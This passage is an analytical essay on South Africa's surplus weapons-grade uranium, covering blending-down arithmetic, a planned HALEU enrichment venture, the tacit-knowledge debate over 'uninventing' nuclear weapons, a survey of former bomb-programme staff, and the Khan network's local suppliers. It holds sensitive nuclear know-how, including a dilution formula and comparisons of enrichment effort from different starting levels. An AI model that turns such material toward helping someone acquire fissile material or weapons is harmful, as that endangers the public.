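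Minty's position is coherent and close to the policy Pretorius describes, in which South Africa would give up its HEU as part of a wider bargain. But it is hard to reconcile with the commercial argument for keeping the uranium. The uranium gives South Africa leverage largely because other governments fear it could end up in a bomb. If it were only a raw material for medicine, Washington would have had little reason to bargain for it. There is also little sign that the leverage has worked, since the nuclear powers have not offered to disarm in exchange.

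Officials also objected to being singled out. Donald Gips, the American ambassador from 2009 to 2013, recalled private complaints that Washington thought Africans "cannot be trusted to keep nuclear materials". In IOL's *Uranium stockpile will stay in country*, an official says that handing over the uranium would mean admitting that South Africa could not be a safe custodian of the technology. Zuma told the Seoul summit that South Africa's obligations allowed it to enrich uranium to any level for peaceful purposes. A government that wanted to preserve that right would be wary of conceding that its existing HEU was illegitimate.

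The Center for Public Integrity also heard from South Africans who thought the uranium gave their country the standing of Japan, which has no nuclear weapons but could evidently build them. This is the only reason for keeping the uranium that treats the ability to build a bomb as a benefit. It doesn't show that anyone in government planned to build one, and the foreign minister said in 2014 that building a bomb again was "past history".

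### What dilution would do

Obama's 2011 proposal relied on dilution, also known as blending down. Workers mix HEU with natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium until the share of uranium-235 falls below the level needed for weapons. The mixing is easy, but reversing it requires an enrichment plant.

The amount of diluent follows from a material balance like the one the inspectors drew up for the Y-Plant:

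D = H × (h − t) / (t − d)

H is the mass of HEU and D the mass of diluent. The lower-case letters are the fractions of uranium-235: h in the HEU, d in the diluent and t in the mixture. South Africa's unused weapons uranium is roughly 235 kg, enriched to an average of 85 per cent. Diluting it to 19.75 per cent, just under the HEU threshold, would take about 800 kg of natural uranium, while reaching 4.5 per cent, a typical level for power-station fuel, would take about 5 tonnes.

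The choice between those two levels greatly affects how reversible the step is. The table shows how much uranium-238 a plant would have to remove, per kilogram of uranium-235, to get back to 90 per cent enrichment. The figures do not account for the uranium-235 that a real plant loses in its waste.

| Starting material | Total uranium (kg) | Uranium-238 to remove (kg) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural uranium, 0.71% | 141 | 140 |
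| Power-station fuel, 4.5% | 22 | 21 |
| Just under the threshold, 19.75% | 5 | 4 |

Most of the enrichment work is therefore already done when a plant starts at 19.75 per cent. The table exaggerates this somewhat, since uranium-238 gets harder to remove as it becomes scarcer, but the order is right. The 20 per cent line is also partly a convention. Friess, Kütt and colleagues note in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024* that uranium enriched above 10 per cent could in theory make a practical weapon.

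Dilution has advantages over burying or guarding the material. Inspectors can verify it by measuring the uranium before and after mixing. A thief could not make a bomb from the diluted uranium without an enrichment plant. The owner also keeps the uranium-235, which still has value as fuel. Albright thought South Africa would do better to sell or barter the HEU to the United States or France for low-enriched uranium, because it would avoid the cost of blending.

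South Africa had already blended down HEU twice without any outside request. In the late 1980s the Y-Plant was producing more HEU than the weapons programme needed, so the AEC mixed 92 kg of 90 per cent enriched uranium, more than three significant quantities, into imported low-enriched uranium to make fuel for Koeberg. After the plant closed, the AEC blended down another 77 kg of less enriched HEU that it had drained from the cascade. Together, the two operations permanently removed more HEU from potential weapons use than any disarmament agreement with South Africa has.

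### The enrichment plants, old and new

How much diluting the uranium would achieve depends on whether South Africa has an enrichment plant, and it has had none for most of the time since the 1990s. The AEC closed the semi-commercial plant in 1995, five years after the Y-Plant, and gave up its laser project in 1997. In its 2008 nuclear policy, quoted in the Institute for Security Studies' *South Africa not Playing a Double Nuclear Game*, the government said that the country had no enrichment infrastructure and no economically proven enrichment technology. It also said that it would look into resuming enrichment.

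In 2026 South Africa took concrete steps to resume uranium enrichment. World Nuclear News' *Joint venture to produce HALEU in South Africa* (2026) reports a binding agreement in October between Necsa and Quantum Leap Energy, a subsidiary of ASP Isotopes. They plan to build a test facility and then a commercial plant at Pelindaba to produce high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to between 5 and 20 per cent and which the industry wants for new kinds of reactor. Quantum Leap will own about 80 per cent of the venture and Necsa the rest. In July the energy ministry gave Quantum Leap permission to acquire and use nuclear material and equipment for enrichment work, and refurbishment of an old test building has started.

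ASP Isotopes traces its origins to South Africa's enrichment programme of the 1980s. It has an aerodynamic process, which works best on light elements, and a laser process, so the uranium plant will presumably use lasers. The first customer is TerraPower, an American reactor developer. It has arranged to buy newly enriched uranium from the same site as the HEU that Obama asked South Africa to turn into reactor fuel fifteen years earlier.

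In November, Necsa said it was working to re-establish uranium conversion, enrichment and fuel fabrication, according to World Nuclear News' *South Africa moving ahead on new nuclear plans* (2026). The government wants 5.2 gigawatts of new nuclear power by 2039, nearly three times Koeberg's capacity, and Necsa would like to reduce the country's reliance on imported fuel. None of this is certain to happen. Tyobeka, a specialist quoted by Daily Investor, has a more cautious proposal. He would buy enriched uranium abroad at first and rebuild the fuel-making skills, because a new enrichment industry would need substantial investment.

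### Safeguarded, but still there

The case for South Africa's arrangement is that someone would have to take the uranium out of an inspected vault, shape it and build a device around it before it became a weapon. The IAEA monitors the vault remotely from Vienna around the clock and also makes unannounced inspections. A government that removed even one significant quantity could expect other countries to find out quickly. The IAEA has made dozens of such inspections and has not reported anything missing.

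This is a good answer to the fear of secret rearmament, but a weaker one to a government willing to rearm openly. Such a government could withdraw from the NPT on three months' notice, or lock the inspectors out, and the uranium would still be in the vault. Detection helps only if other countries have time to respond, and keeping the HEU greatly shortens that time. The Y-Plant produced its first small quantity of HEU seven years after construction began, and a future government that already had the ingots could skip those years.

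On balance, safeguards have made the HEU fairly safe from misuse by the governments South Africa has had so far, but they have done much less to make the country's disarmament hard to reverse. Diluting the uranium to power-station level would have forced any later government to build an enrichment plant before it could make weapons, a large project that would be difficult to hide. South Africa could have diluted it after 2017 without losing any isotope shipments. It refused mostly for reasons of status, rights and bargaining power, which may well be good reasons, but the refusal left its disarmament easier to reverse.

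If the HALEU plant opens, South Africa will have a lawful, inspected facility that does most of the enrichment needed to make weapons-grade uranium. Diluting the old stock to just under 20 per cent would then offer less protection than it would have in 2011, when the country had no way to enrich it again.

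## Tacit knowledge: whether nuclear weapons can be uninvented

The HEU at Pelindaba would spare a future South African government the slowest step in making a bomb, but the government would still need people who could cast and machine the metal and build a working device. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, think a country can lose such skills even if it keeps every drawing. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they concluded that nuclear weapons could, in a qualified sense, be "uninvented". MacKenzie reprinted the article almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

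### The argument

Explicit knowledge is what people can put into words or symbols, so they can store it, copy it and send it to strangers. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has fully put into words, and perhaps nobody can. MacKenzie and Spinardi give the example of riding a bicycle. Most of us can do it but hardly any of us can explain how, so we teach children by showing them and letting them make mistakes.

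Their argument about weapons runs roughly as follows:

1. Designing and building nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge as well as explicit knowledge.
2. Tacit knowledge passes from person to person, mostly when people work together, and it decays without practice.
3. So if all design and production stopped for long enough, the knowledge would die with the people who had it.
4. Nobody can recover lost tacit knowledge from documents, because the documents never contained it. Regaining it need not be any easier than acquiring it the first time.
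5. So a later programme would partly have to reinvent nuclear weapons, even if it had full records of the old ones.

By "long enough" they mean perhaps two generations. They do not discuss whether such a pause is likely or desirable, and they accept that most of the explicit knowledge will stay public. They expect the loss of tacit knowledge to slow a country down. They compare tacit knowledge to friction, and suggest that in a world with open borders and good intelligence agencies, other countries might detect a slow return to weapons before it succeeded. Uninvention in this sense is one way to make disarmament more irreversible, meaning harder and riskier to undo.

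### Copying the first bomb

Their first evidence is the history of the weapons programmes, starting with the American one. By April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber could explain the idea of an atomic bomb to new recruits at Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory in New Mexico, in five lectures. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to bother joining, because putting a bomb together would be easy once the plutonium was available. The first plan for the laboratory was for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

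Most of the unexpected work was practical. The physicists had assumed they could buy a suitable gun from the army or navy, but neither made one. They had to learn how to refine and shape uranium, and how to mould explosives without cracks or bubbles. Their early calculations on implosion were too formal to be much use until Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on fluid flow, supplied the physical intuition.

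This history alone doesn't show that the missing knowledge was tacit. As MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, it could have been explicit engineering knowledge that physicists happened not to have. Attempts to copy the bomb are better evidence because the copiers started with the explicit knowledge.

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description and diagram of the Nagasaki bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, decided that copying it would be safest. Officials asked why he needed as many as 70 people, but he eventually needed many times that number. The copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Khariton later said that the information from Fuchs had not substantially reduced the experimental work.

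Britain also set out to copy the Nagasaki bomb, and it had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos and who wrote a manual from memory. It still took five years, changed the design twice, and had more than a thousand people working on the weapon by 1952. This case both supports the thesis and complicates it. If tacit knowledge passes through people, the British should have been faster than the Soviets, who had no Los Alamos veterans. MacKenzie and Spinardi blame Britain's smaller resources and obstruction by other parts of the state. They add that the veterans had not taken part in every kind of work at Los Alamos and knew little about plutonium metallurgy. These explanations are reasonable, but they also show that the length of a programme is only a loose measure of what its members knew.

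The dates they collected for seven programmes give the following intervals:

| Country | Work began | First atomic device | Years taken | Further years to a hydrogen bomb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 8 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | 3 |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 | – |
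| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | – |

No later country built its first device faster than the United States had, although all of them knew that it could be done. But the times in the table cover both designing the bomb and producing the plutonium or HEU for it, which every country had to do for itself. South Africa had a device ready except for its core in mid-1977, then waited more than two years for the Y-Plant to produce the core, so at least a quarter of its eight years had nothing to do with bomb-building skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that the times combine the two tasks, and they decline to estimate how long design alone took. They also accept that tacit knowledge seems to matter less for hydrogen bombs, since three of the four later countries went from a fission bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than the United States had.

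Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, is a clearer test of the role of tacit knowledge because it could draw on the national stock of fissile material. It opened in California in 1952 with full access to Los Alamos's documents, though relations between the two laboratories were bad and face-to-face help was not always easy to get. Its first two bombs, tested in 1953, failed so badly that one left its test tower standing, and it had no successful test until 1955. However, Livermore had chosen to try new designs, which was harder than copying old ones. The first tests by foreign programmes all seem to have succeeded, and MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that this counts against their argument.

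### What the designers couldn't write down

Their second body of evidence is interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American laboratories. By the 1980s these people designed weapons with computer programs of up to a million lines, but they didn't consider the explicit knowledge in those programs complete. They said the programs left out major pieces of physics, and they called a prediction "pretty good" if the explosion came within 25 per cent of it.

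Designers filled this gap with judgement. A new designer with the right training in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained, mostly by working beside older designers and comparing predictions with test results. One designer tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but gave up. In the late 1980s the United States had between fifty and seventy experienced designers. Factories also depended on them. For each type of weapon, Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 queries a month about whether a nick or scratch on a part mattered.

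The designers had a stake in claiming that only tests could train a designer's judgement, since many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests and this was their best argument. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favoured a ban said the same, as did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to talk up the programs. I find no good reason to doubt what the designers say about their own weapons.

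But decades of pressure to make those warheads smaller and lighter had pushed them close to what the designers called "the cliff", where a slight change in conditions can make a weapon fail. A bigger, cruder bomb is less sensitive to such changes, and MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that the need for judgement is debatable in that case.

### Three physicists and a library

Livermore had tested how far explicit knowledge could take a beginner thirty years before their article. The National Security Archive (2025) has published declassified records of the project, called the Nth Country Experiment after the unknown next country to get the bomb. In 1964 the laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon from published sources alone, and a third joined them the next year. None of them had worked on weapons. They could use the laboratory's computers. They could communicate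 with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions.

They chose an implosion weapon, partly because it was the more interesting problem, and finished the design in about three years of part-time work. The laboratory's experts judged that it would have worked, with a yield of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's.

The rule about writing makes the project unusually good evidence against the first step of the argument, because it prevented the face-to-face contact through which tacit knowledge is supposed to pass. The three men had some tacit knowledge from years of training in physics. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the project's report, doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these were in the top quarter of American doctorates. But good physicists would still exist in a disarmed world. The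 skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi expect to die out is the specialist kind that weapons designers teach one another, and the three men managed without it.

But they produced only a design on paper. They assumed that their imaginary country had explosives plants, workshops and several hundred employees. They never had to cast or machine anything, which was the sort of work the Soviet and British teams had mainly struggled with. Frank himself remarked that stolen blueprints would convey some basic facts, but that understanding was much harder to transfer. So the experiment is strong evidence about designing a bomb but only weak evidence about building one.

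Gun-type devices weaken the argument further. The three physicists said they could have submitted a gun-type design much sooner. Builders can find most of their mistakes without a nuclear explosion by firing the mechanism with natural uranium, so they don't need a veteran to warn them about those mistakes. According to Barletta and Ellington, the Atomic Energy Board ran such a test in 1976, using a full-scale model with a natural uranium projectile. Builders do still need someone who can safely handle and shape HEU. They can practise only part of this work on natural uranium, because it can't start a chain reaction by accident as HEU can.

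Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that anyone with the nuclear material could make a crude weapon with ordinary tools. He later put his name to a more cautious analysis, which held that the published methods were unlikely to go smoothly for people without experience. Nobody is known to have tried. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore leave open the possibility that a crude bomb could be made with little skill, and they mention South Africa as a possible exception to their account of large, laborious programmes. In their newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they say that South Africa did take short cuts to some extent.

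### What happened when testing stopped

The claim that unused skills decay is plausible in general, and the American laboratories provide some evidence of how quickly it can happen. The United States stopped testing for about three years from 1958. Some senior staff left, and several designers recalled that people, especially the young ones, began to trust their calculations too much. When testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected many of their weapons. The staff still knew the physics but had lost their sense of when the computer was wrong.

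The United States stopped nuclear testing again in 1992 and has not resumed. At first the designers' craft seemed at risk. Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* quotes Linton Brooks, then head of the agency that runs the weapons laboratories, calling designers an endangered species. The government responded by funding the laboratories. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, they got some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and continued underground experiments with plutonium that stop short of a nuclear explosion. These facilities helped them recruit and train a new generation of weapons scientists. Senior managers still say that the weapons' reliability ultimately depends on expert judgement.

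So the designers were right that judgement matters, but they seem to have been too pessimistic about passing it on. Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, and his colleague Christopher Henke have described the laboratories' response as a kind of repair, in which weapons scientists rebuilt the credibility of their knowledge around new tools and institutions. If that is right, people can keep tacit knowledge from running down after an old form of practice ends by adopting a new one, as long as someone funds the work.

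The American case is a limited guide to South Africa, because no government works to preserve its weapons skills after it disarms. The United States kept its weapons, laboratories and apprentices. Its experience suggests that a state which wants to preserve these skills can mostly do so, at great expense, but it offers little evidence of how fast they fade when everyone stops. Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, thinks they could fade a good deal. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes his warning that in something as sophisticated as weapons design it can be "terribly hard to re-learn" old abilities after a long absence. Like the interview evidence, his warning depends heavily on the work being sophisticated.

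### The second inventor's advantages

Even if the skills died out, a second invention would not necessarily be as hard as the first. In 1942 nobody knew whether an atomic bomb was possible, and the Americans pursued several methods at once in case some failed. A later programme can choose one method already known to work. The Soviet Union gave its bomb project top priority only after Hiroshima, and Britain's test in 1952 helped persuade French officials that the bomb was not just for superpowers. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that this belief in the bomb's feasibility is very unlikely to disappear.

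A later programme could also buy much of what Los Alamos had to invent. In 1944 a team made up largely of scientists' wives worked through the implosion calculations on hand-operated machines. By the mid-1990s it was easy to buy a computer as fast as those the weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s, and ordinary computers have improved enormously since. Artificial intelligence may also supply some of the expertise. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) suggests that in the worst case the most advanced systems could rival whole weapon design teams within a few years, especially by compressing tacit knowledge, though it adds that their expertise is often narrow and can be less reliable than a human researcher's.

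MacKenzie and Spinardi answer the point about equipment with the example of Iraq. Its programme had plenty of money, a thorough collection of published research, weapons-related computer programs and a lot of specialised foreign machinery. After more than a decade it had produced several designs, each better than the last, but no final one, and inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War found a shortage of skilled people. Iraq also lacked enough nuclear material for a bomb, and Israel had destroyed its main reactor in 1981, so skill was only one of its problems. Still, Kelley, who inspected both countries' programmes, thinks South Africa achieved far more with meagre resources than Iraq did with its oil money, which is hard to explain if equipment is the deciding factor.

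Some of the skills needed to build nuclear weapons can also come from other industries. Nuclear power stations and research reactors employ people who understand how neutrons behave in uranium, and conventional arms factories employ people who understand explosives. MacKenzie and Spinardi cite South Africa, where foreign help with nuclear power had made engineers and scientists more competent without directly aiding the bomb programme. A country that disarms but keeps such industries still has people who use some of these skills every day.

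The word "reinvention" raises a further difficulty. MacKenzie and Spinardi mention archaeologists who have taught themselves to make Stone Age flint tools but can't be sure that their technique is the original one. This matters to an archaeologist, but a government that wants a bomb doesn't care whether it has recovered the old skill or found a new one, provided the bomb works. Other countries need to know how long the work would take. The argument gives a reason to expect delay, especially if a country must also produce its nuclear material from scratch, but it doesn't show how long the delay would be. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves insist that uninvention would need control over that material and a change in what governments want, as well as the loss of skills. South Africa still has its ingots in the vault, so it meets the condition about material only as long as the safeguards hold.

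### From the physicists to the engineers

South Africa came close to testing the importance of tacit knowledge in 1979, when the government transferred the weapons from the Atomic Energy Board to Armscor. Kelley says that the Board's reactor division supplied the basic design and designed the Circle plant, but that its scientists then had no part in the work there. Some of them lost interest in a secret programme that had become a career dead end. Circle's staff were mechanical and aerospace engineers, who knew about reliability, manufacturing and security but did not understand physics. On this account, Armscor received the explicit knowledge without most of the people who had produced it, and MacKenzie and Spinardi would expect trouble in that situation.

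The Board had built its first device, without HEU, in about three years. Although Armscor had a design to start from, it did not complete a prototype until 1982 or a version that met all its requirements until August 1987. Kelley dates the first fully deliverable production devices to June 1988.

The first three years can easily be explained without any loss of knowledge, because Armscor had to build Circle first and the accident at the Y-Plant had interrupted the supply of enriched uranium. The five years after 1982 are harder to explain this way, because by then Armscor had a plant, a prototype and a growing supply of HEU.

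The two explanations for that gap, the IAEA's rigorous qualification programme and Kelley's safety defect, are closer than they look. Qualification is the testing a design must pass before anyone will rely on it. It is meant to find defects, and a team that found a bad one would have to redesign the mechanism and begin the tests again. The explanations differ mostly in how much credit Armscor deserves, since its engineers were being careful in the IAEA's version and were stuck in Kelley's. Kelley's version better explains why nothing came off the production line for five years, but the IAEA's helps explain why the engineers didn't build the flawed version and accept the risk.

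Kelley also blames the programme's wider failure on poor communication between scientists, engineers and soldiers, who had very different working cultures. But the physicists' absence does not explain Armscor's delay, because the defect was mechanical and mechanical safety was the engineers' own subject. The engineers had not trusted the Board's 1979 device to be safe. Nobody at the Board had ever made a bomb that an aircraft could safely carry, so nobody there could have passed on the skill.

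The delay therefore supports the thesis only modestly. It shows that a competent team with a working design and a finished example can still spend years learning to make a weapon it trusts. It doesn't show that knowledge was lost in the handover, because the main problem seems to have been new to everyone. The pace was also partly a choice. The armed forces showed little enthusiasm for the bomb, Kelley thinks the engineers were probably short of money, and he takes the slow repair as a sign that nuclear weapons were not vital to the war in Angola. A government in a hurry could have lowered its safety standards or exploded the 1979 device, which had its HEU throughout those years.

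Implosion is a better place to look for the effect that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe. In the late 1980s Armscor assigned mechanical engineers at the new Advena laboratories to work on it. Kelley thinks they would have needed years to develop the necessary skills, although Somchem, where the Board's team had once borrowed space, had experienced people, test facilities and computer programs that could have given them a quick start. Armscor told ISIS that it never carried out an implosion test, but Kelley describes a small one in 1990, on an aluminium ball. The blast started a brush fire, and the team never found the ball, whose dents were supposed to show how evenly the explosives had fired.

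## Personnel: where the programme's staff and suppliers went

The people who built South Africa's bombs were 37 years old on average when they left the programme, so most had half a career ahead of them. Nearly all the public evidence about what they did next comes from a 2004 survey by André Buys, an engineering professor, who reported it in the University of Pretoria's *Proliferation Risk Assessment of Former Nuclear Explosives/Weapons Program Personnel* (2007). He found no weapons builder who had helped another country get the bomb. South African courts later convicted two men of aiding foreign nuclear programmes, but both came from a firm that had supplied the enrichment plants, and the survey covered only the weapons staff.

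### Who answered the survey

Buys estimated that about 400 people had worked directly on nuclear explosives between 1970 and 1993, either in the Atomic Energy Board's reactor division or at Circle and Advena. (The figure of about 1,000 from the 1993 workshop in Zimbabwe presumably includes the people who made the uranium.) The employers' contact details were more than a decade out of date, so he relied on an informal list that former colleagues kept. In March 2004 he sent out 272 questionnaires, of which 258 arrived and 125 came back, a response rate of 48.4 per cent. He discarded seven replies from people who had joined the Board's division after its explosives work ended, which left 118.

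The respondents had chosen themselves, so Buys treated their 118 replies as worth only 59 from a random sample. His margin of error for a reported share p is 2 × √(p(1 − p)/59), which is largest when p is a half:

2 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 59) = 0.13

A reported 50 per cent could therefore mean anything from 37 to 63 per cent, and that range allows for chance but not for bias. If people with something to hide threw the form away, the results would be misleading however many others replied. Buys checked that the proportion of women among the respondents did not differ significantly from the proportion on the list, but this does little to show whether people with grievances or people who had emigrated replied. Only one person on the list had an address abroad.

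Buys had also been Circle's plant manager from 1981, so many of the respondents were answering their old boss. He promised to keep the replies confidential, but he numbered the forms and kept the list matching numbers to names. His familiar name probably helped the response rate. Hardly anyone would confess to a serious crime on such a form, and Buys asked about job offers and work abroad, not whether anyone had passed on information. The answers about jobs and pay are easier to trust, since the respondents had less reason to distort them.

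### Jobs, pay and grievances

Most of the staff stayed on after 1989 to dismantle the devices and then to look for civilian work that Advena could do. The first large layoffs came in 1991 and the last in 1993, when the plant closed. The whole arms industry was shrinking at the time, so there were few places elsewhere in it for bomb-builders. How people left made a great difference to what happened next:

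| How they left | Share of staff | Joined another firm or started one | Out of work or retired | "Very dissatisfied" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laid off | 38% | 33% | 63% | 71% |
| Moved within the state group | 31% | 3% | 0% | 22% |
| Resigned | 27% | 90% | 10% | 19% |

(The middle two figures for those laid off include a few people who retired.)

Half of those who lost their jobs were out of work for six months or more. Most had found something within a year, but 13 per cent, about four people in the sample, were still unemployed after four years. Armscor gave one week's severance pay for each year of service, and Denel, the state company that took over its factories in 1992, gave two. Even at Denel's rate, someone with the average seven and a half years of service would have received less than four months' pay, not enough to cover six months without work. Nearly half of those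 laid off called their package unfair. Across the whole sample, income fell for 44 per cent and rose for 22 per cent.

Two figures in the last column of the table differ from those in the study's own summary, which gives the share who were very dissatisfied as only 6 per cent of those who resigned and 8 per cent of those who moved. The summary printed head counts as percentages. The full results show 6 people out of 32 and 8 out of 37, or 19 and 22 per cent. The contrast with the laid-off staff is still large, though much smaller than the summary suggests.

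Buys also calculated the "very dissatisfied" label rather than asking people to choose it. Each person received seven scores, which were multiplied together, and a product below 0.5 counted as very dissatisfied. Someone whose income fell (0.5), who felt a sense of loss when the programme ended (0.8) and whose other five scores were neutral (1 each) would get 0.4. That person would be placed in the unhappiest group even after finding a job at once and considering the severance fair. Some of the contrast in the results also comes from the design of the index, because one score was for unfair severance and another for months out of work, and both applied mainly to people who had lost their jobs.

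When Buys asked directly about grudges, only 8.5 per cent, or about ten people, said they had left with one. Even if all ten were among the 45 laid off, they would make up less than a quarter of that group. Staff could choose more than one answer about the decision itself. Two-thirds said they had been proud of the work and felt its loss, about half were glad the programme had ended, and 14 per cent thought South Africa should have kept its bombs.

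In the survey, a quarter of respondents said their next job was directly related to the weapons work, and another 37.5 per cent said it was somewhat related. The rest used only their basic training or nothing at all. The skills that staff kept using were probably general ones, such as electronics and mechanical design, since few employers other than the AEC needed anyone to handle HEU.

Sixteen respondents, almost half of those who had started at the Board, moved to Circle in 1981, so Armscor acquired some experienced people along with the designs. Kelley's description of Circle's staff as mechanical and aerospace engineers doesn't account for this experience. Few of those who moved can have been physicists, though, because physicists made up 19 per cent of the Board's respondents and 4 per cent of Circle's. That fits Kelley's complaint that Circle didn't understand physics.

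### What they knew and who asked for it

Two-thirds of the respondents said they had received a secrecy briefing when the programme ended, but they remembered different rules. Just over half believed everything was still top secret, while about a fifth thought only technical details were. One thought secrecy had lapsed when South Africa signed the NPT, and another had signed a form promising to deny all knowledge of the project. One respondent wrote, "I talk freely but nobody is very interested". Some who had kept completely silent were surprised when the government made the story public.

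Foreign governments do not seem to have been very interested either, at least in the people who replied. Four respondents (3.4 per cent) had received offers of nuclear or arms work abroad, and one of them had not reported the approach at the time. Another respondent knew of somebody who "had a contact in Syria". About 11 per cent had worked overseas, and Buys raised this to 16 per cent by adding six people named by former colleagues. Neither figure measures emigration well, because the question covered temporary jobs and the list had missed nearly everyone living abroad.

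The only defection in the report happened in the late 1970s, long before the programme ended. An employee of the Board left for the United States, told American intelligence about the explosives work and received permanent residence.

Buys used these findings to model how a former employee's knowledge might reach a foreign weapons programme. Someone must be able to find the employee, who must know about designs or production processes and be willing or forced to share that knowledge. Willingness could come from political sympathy, carelessness or a wish for money, and the wish for money would be stronger in people who had lost income or bore a grudge. Buys rated each factor as low, medium or high and concluded that the overall risk had been "moderate to high". He blamed confusion over secrecy and the hardship that followed the layoffs.

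The model is a sensible checklist, but the survey hardly tests it. Buys ran statistical tests on five expected links, such as the one between being laid off and being unemployed, and four held up. None of the five linked hardship to selling secrets, which the survey couldn't test because it had no known seller to compare with everybody else. Buys was surprised that people with such a high risk profile had apparently done nothing wrong. He suggested that they were restrained by criminal law, careful vetting, broadly pro-Western views, the scarcity of offers and a strict need-to-know rule. These explanations are all plausible, but the evidence can't show which of them mattered or whether it was luck.

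### Sixteen people and a threat

In March 1994 sixteen former employees announced that they would sell information about the programme to the highest bidder unless they received better severance pay. They wanted more than $1 million in total, or roughly $60,000 each.

The government had given Advena money to wind up the programme. Many of the staff believed it was meant for them, but Advena spent it on dismantling the weapons and converting the plant. Some of the staff took Denel to court for unfair labour practices, and the threat followed. Armscor obtained an injunction that barred the sixteen from disclosing anything sensitive, and warned that it would prosecute them under the secrecy laws if they did. A US Defense Intelligence Agency telegram of 15 April, less than two weeks before the country's first democratic election, reported on the "disgruntled" scientists and their demand.

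The group then dropped the threat. Some of its members later told Buys that they had been bluffing and had never seriously considered revealing secrets. They would have had to say this even if it were false, since the alternative was to admit planning a crime. But it is probably true, because anyone who meant to sell a bomb design would have been foolish to announce it first.

That also limits how much credit the injunction deserves. It gave sixteen people whose names Armscor already knew a strong reason to keep quiet, but did nothing about any former colleague who felt just as cheated and told nobody.

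### The 1993 law and the agreements South Africa didn't use

By then South Africa had a law aimed at this problem, the Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Act. Parliament passed it in June 1993, three months after de Klerk's disclosure, and it was on the statute book by August. According to Stumpf, the Act made it a crime for any South African citizen to develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles to deliver them, or to help anyone else do so. It also set up a council to control trade in sensitive goods, including "dual-use" equipment, which has both ordinary and weapons uses. Companies needed a permit from the council to make or export such goods. A separate nuclear energy law restricted exports of nuclear material and equipment.

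Buys thought South Africa should have gone further and asked departing staff to sign restraint agreements, as companies do to stop employees from taking trade secrets to a competitor. In the model agreement in his report, the signatory promises, for an indefinite period, not to take part in nuclear weapons work anywhere in the world, not to trade in controlled goods without a permit and not to disclose technical secrets. Buys also proposed compensating signatories for lost income, which he distinguished from paying people to obey the law. He believed such agreements would have lowered the risk substantially.

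This seems too hopeful. Most of what the model agreement forbids was already a crime, and someone willing to risk prison is unlikely to worry about breach of contract. The compensation might have done more good than the signed agreement, whose main advantage would have been to give each person the same clear written rules when they left.

Neither tool can erase what people know or let the state detect when they share it. Laws are more useful once a buyer needs equipment as well as advice, because machines take up floor space and shipping them leaves records.

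The state could at least have kept track of the people. In *Tracking Nuclear Capable Individuals* (2011), a paper for a workshop in Washington, Buys reported that the only staff records Armscor and the AEC's successor still held were about health and safety. He estimated that about 220 of the 400 weapons staff had knowledge that could help a foreign programme, which he considered a manageable number. He proposed an international register of such people under the IAEA, but acknowledged that if it leaked, recruiters could use it to find them.

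### The suppliers

The same paper mentions a much larger group, made up of support staff and the subcontractors, suppliers and agents who had sold parts, materials and services to the enrichment plants and the weapons programme. Buys thought they probably numbered in the thousands. Few of them knew about the bomb. Managers told workers at the Y-Plant that its HEU was for the SAFARI-1 reactor, which was partly true. People who didn't know about the bomb could hardly be briefed on keeping it secret, yet many had skills that a country trying to enrich uranium would want.

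Abdul Qadeer Khan found some of them. Khan, a metallurgist, had built Pakistan's enrichment programme around gas centrifuges, machines that separate isotopes by spinning uranium gas at very high speed. He relied on a network of mostly European suppliers, and later used the network to sell centrifuge technology to other countries, including Iran and Libya. Its South African branch grew out of the country's own enrichment programme:

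- **Krisch Engineering**, a private firm near Johannesburg, was the local agent for the German vacuum company Leybold Heraeus. In the 1970s and early 1980s it supplied equipment to UCOR, the state corporation that ran the enrichment plants before it became part of the AEC.
- **Gerhard Wisser**, a German immigrant, was Krisch's managing director. In a 1984 application for a gun licence, now among the court papers in the Institute for Science and International Security's *South African Documents*, he described his work on government contracts.
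- **Daniel Geiges**, a Swiss engineer, had worked for Wisser since 1978 and became Krisch's design director.
- **Johan Meyer** was a UCOR employee until 1980. He then started his own business and supplied pipework to UCOR as a subcontractor. He later owned Tradefin Engineering, where the Libyan equipment was found.

The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* cites a sworn statement by South Africa's chief counter-proliferation official that Krisch had already imported nuclear equipment in the 1980s in breach of international sanctions. Its customer then was the apartheid government. Gotthard Lerch, who worked for Leybold, knew Wisser from the same period and later supplied Pakistan.

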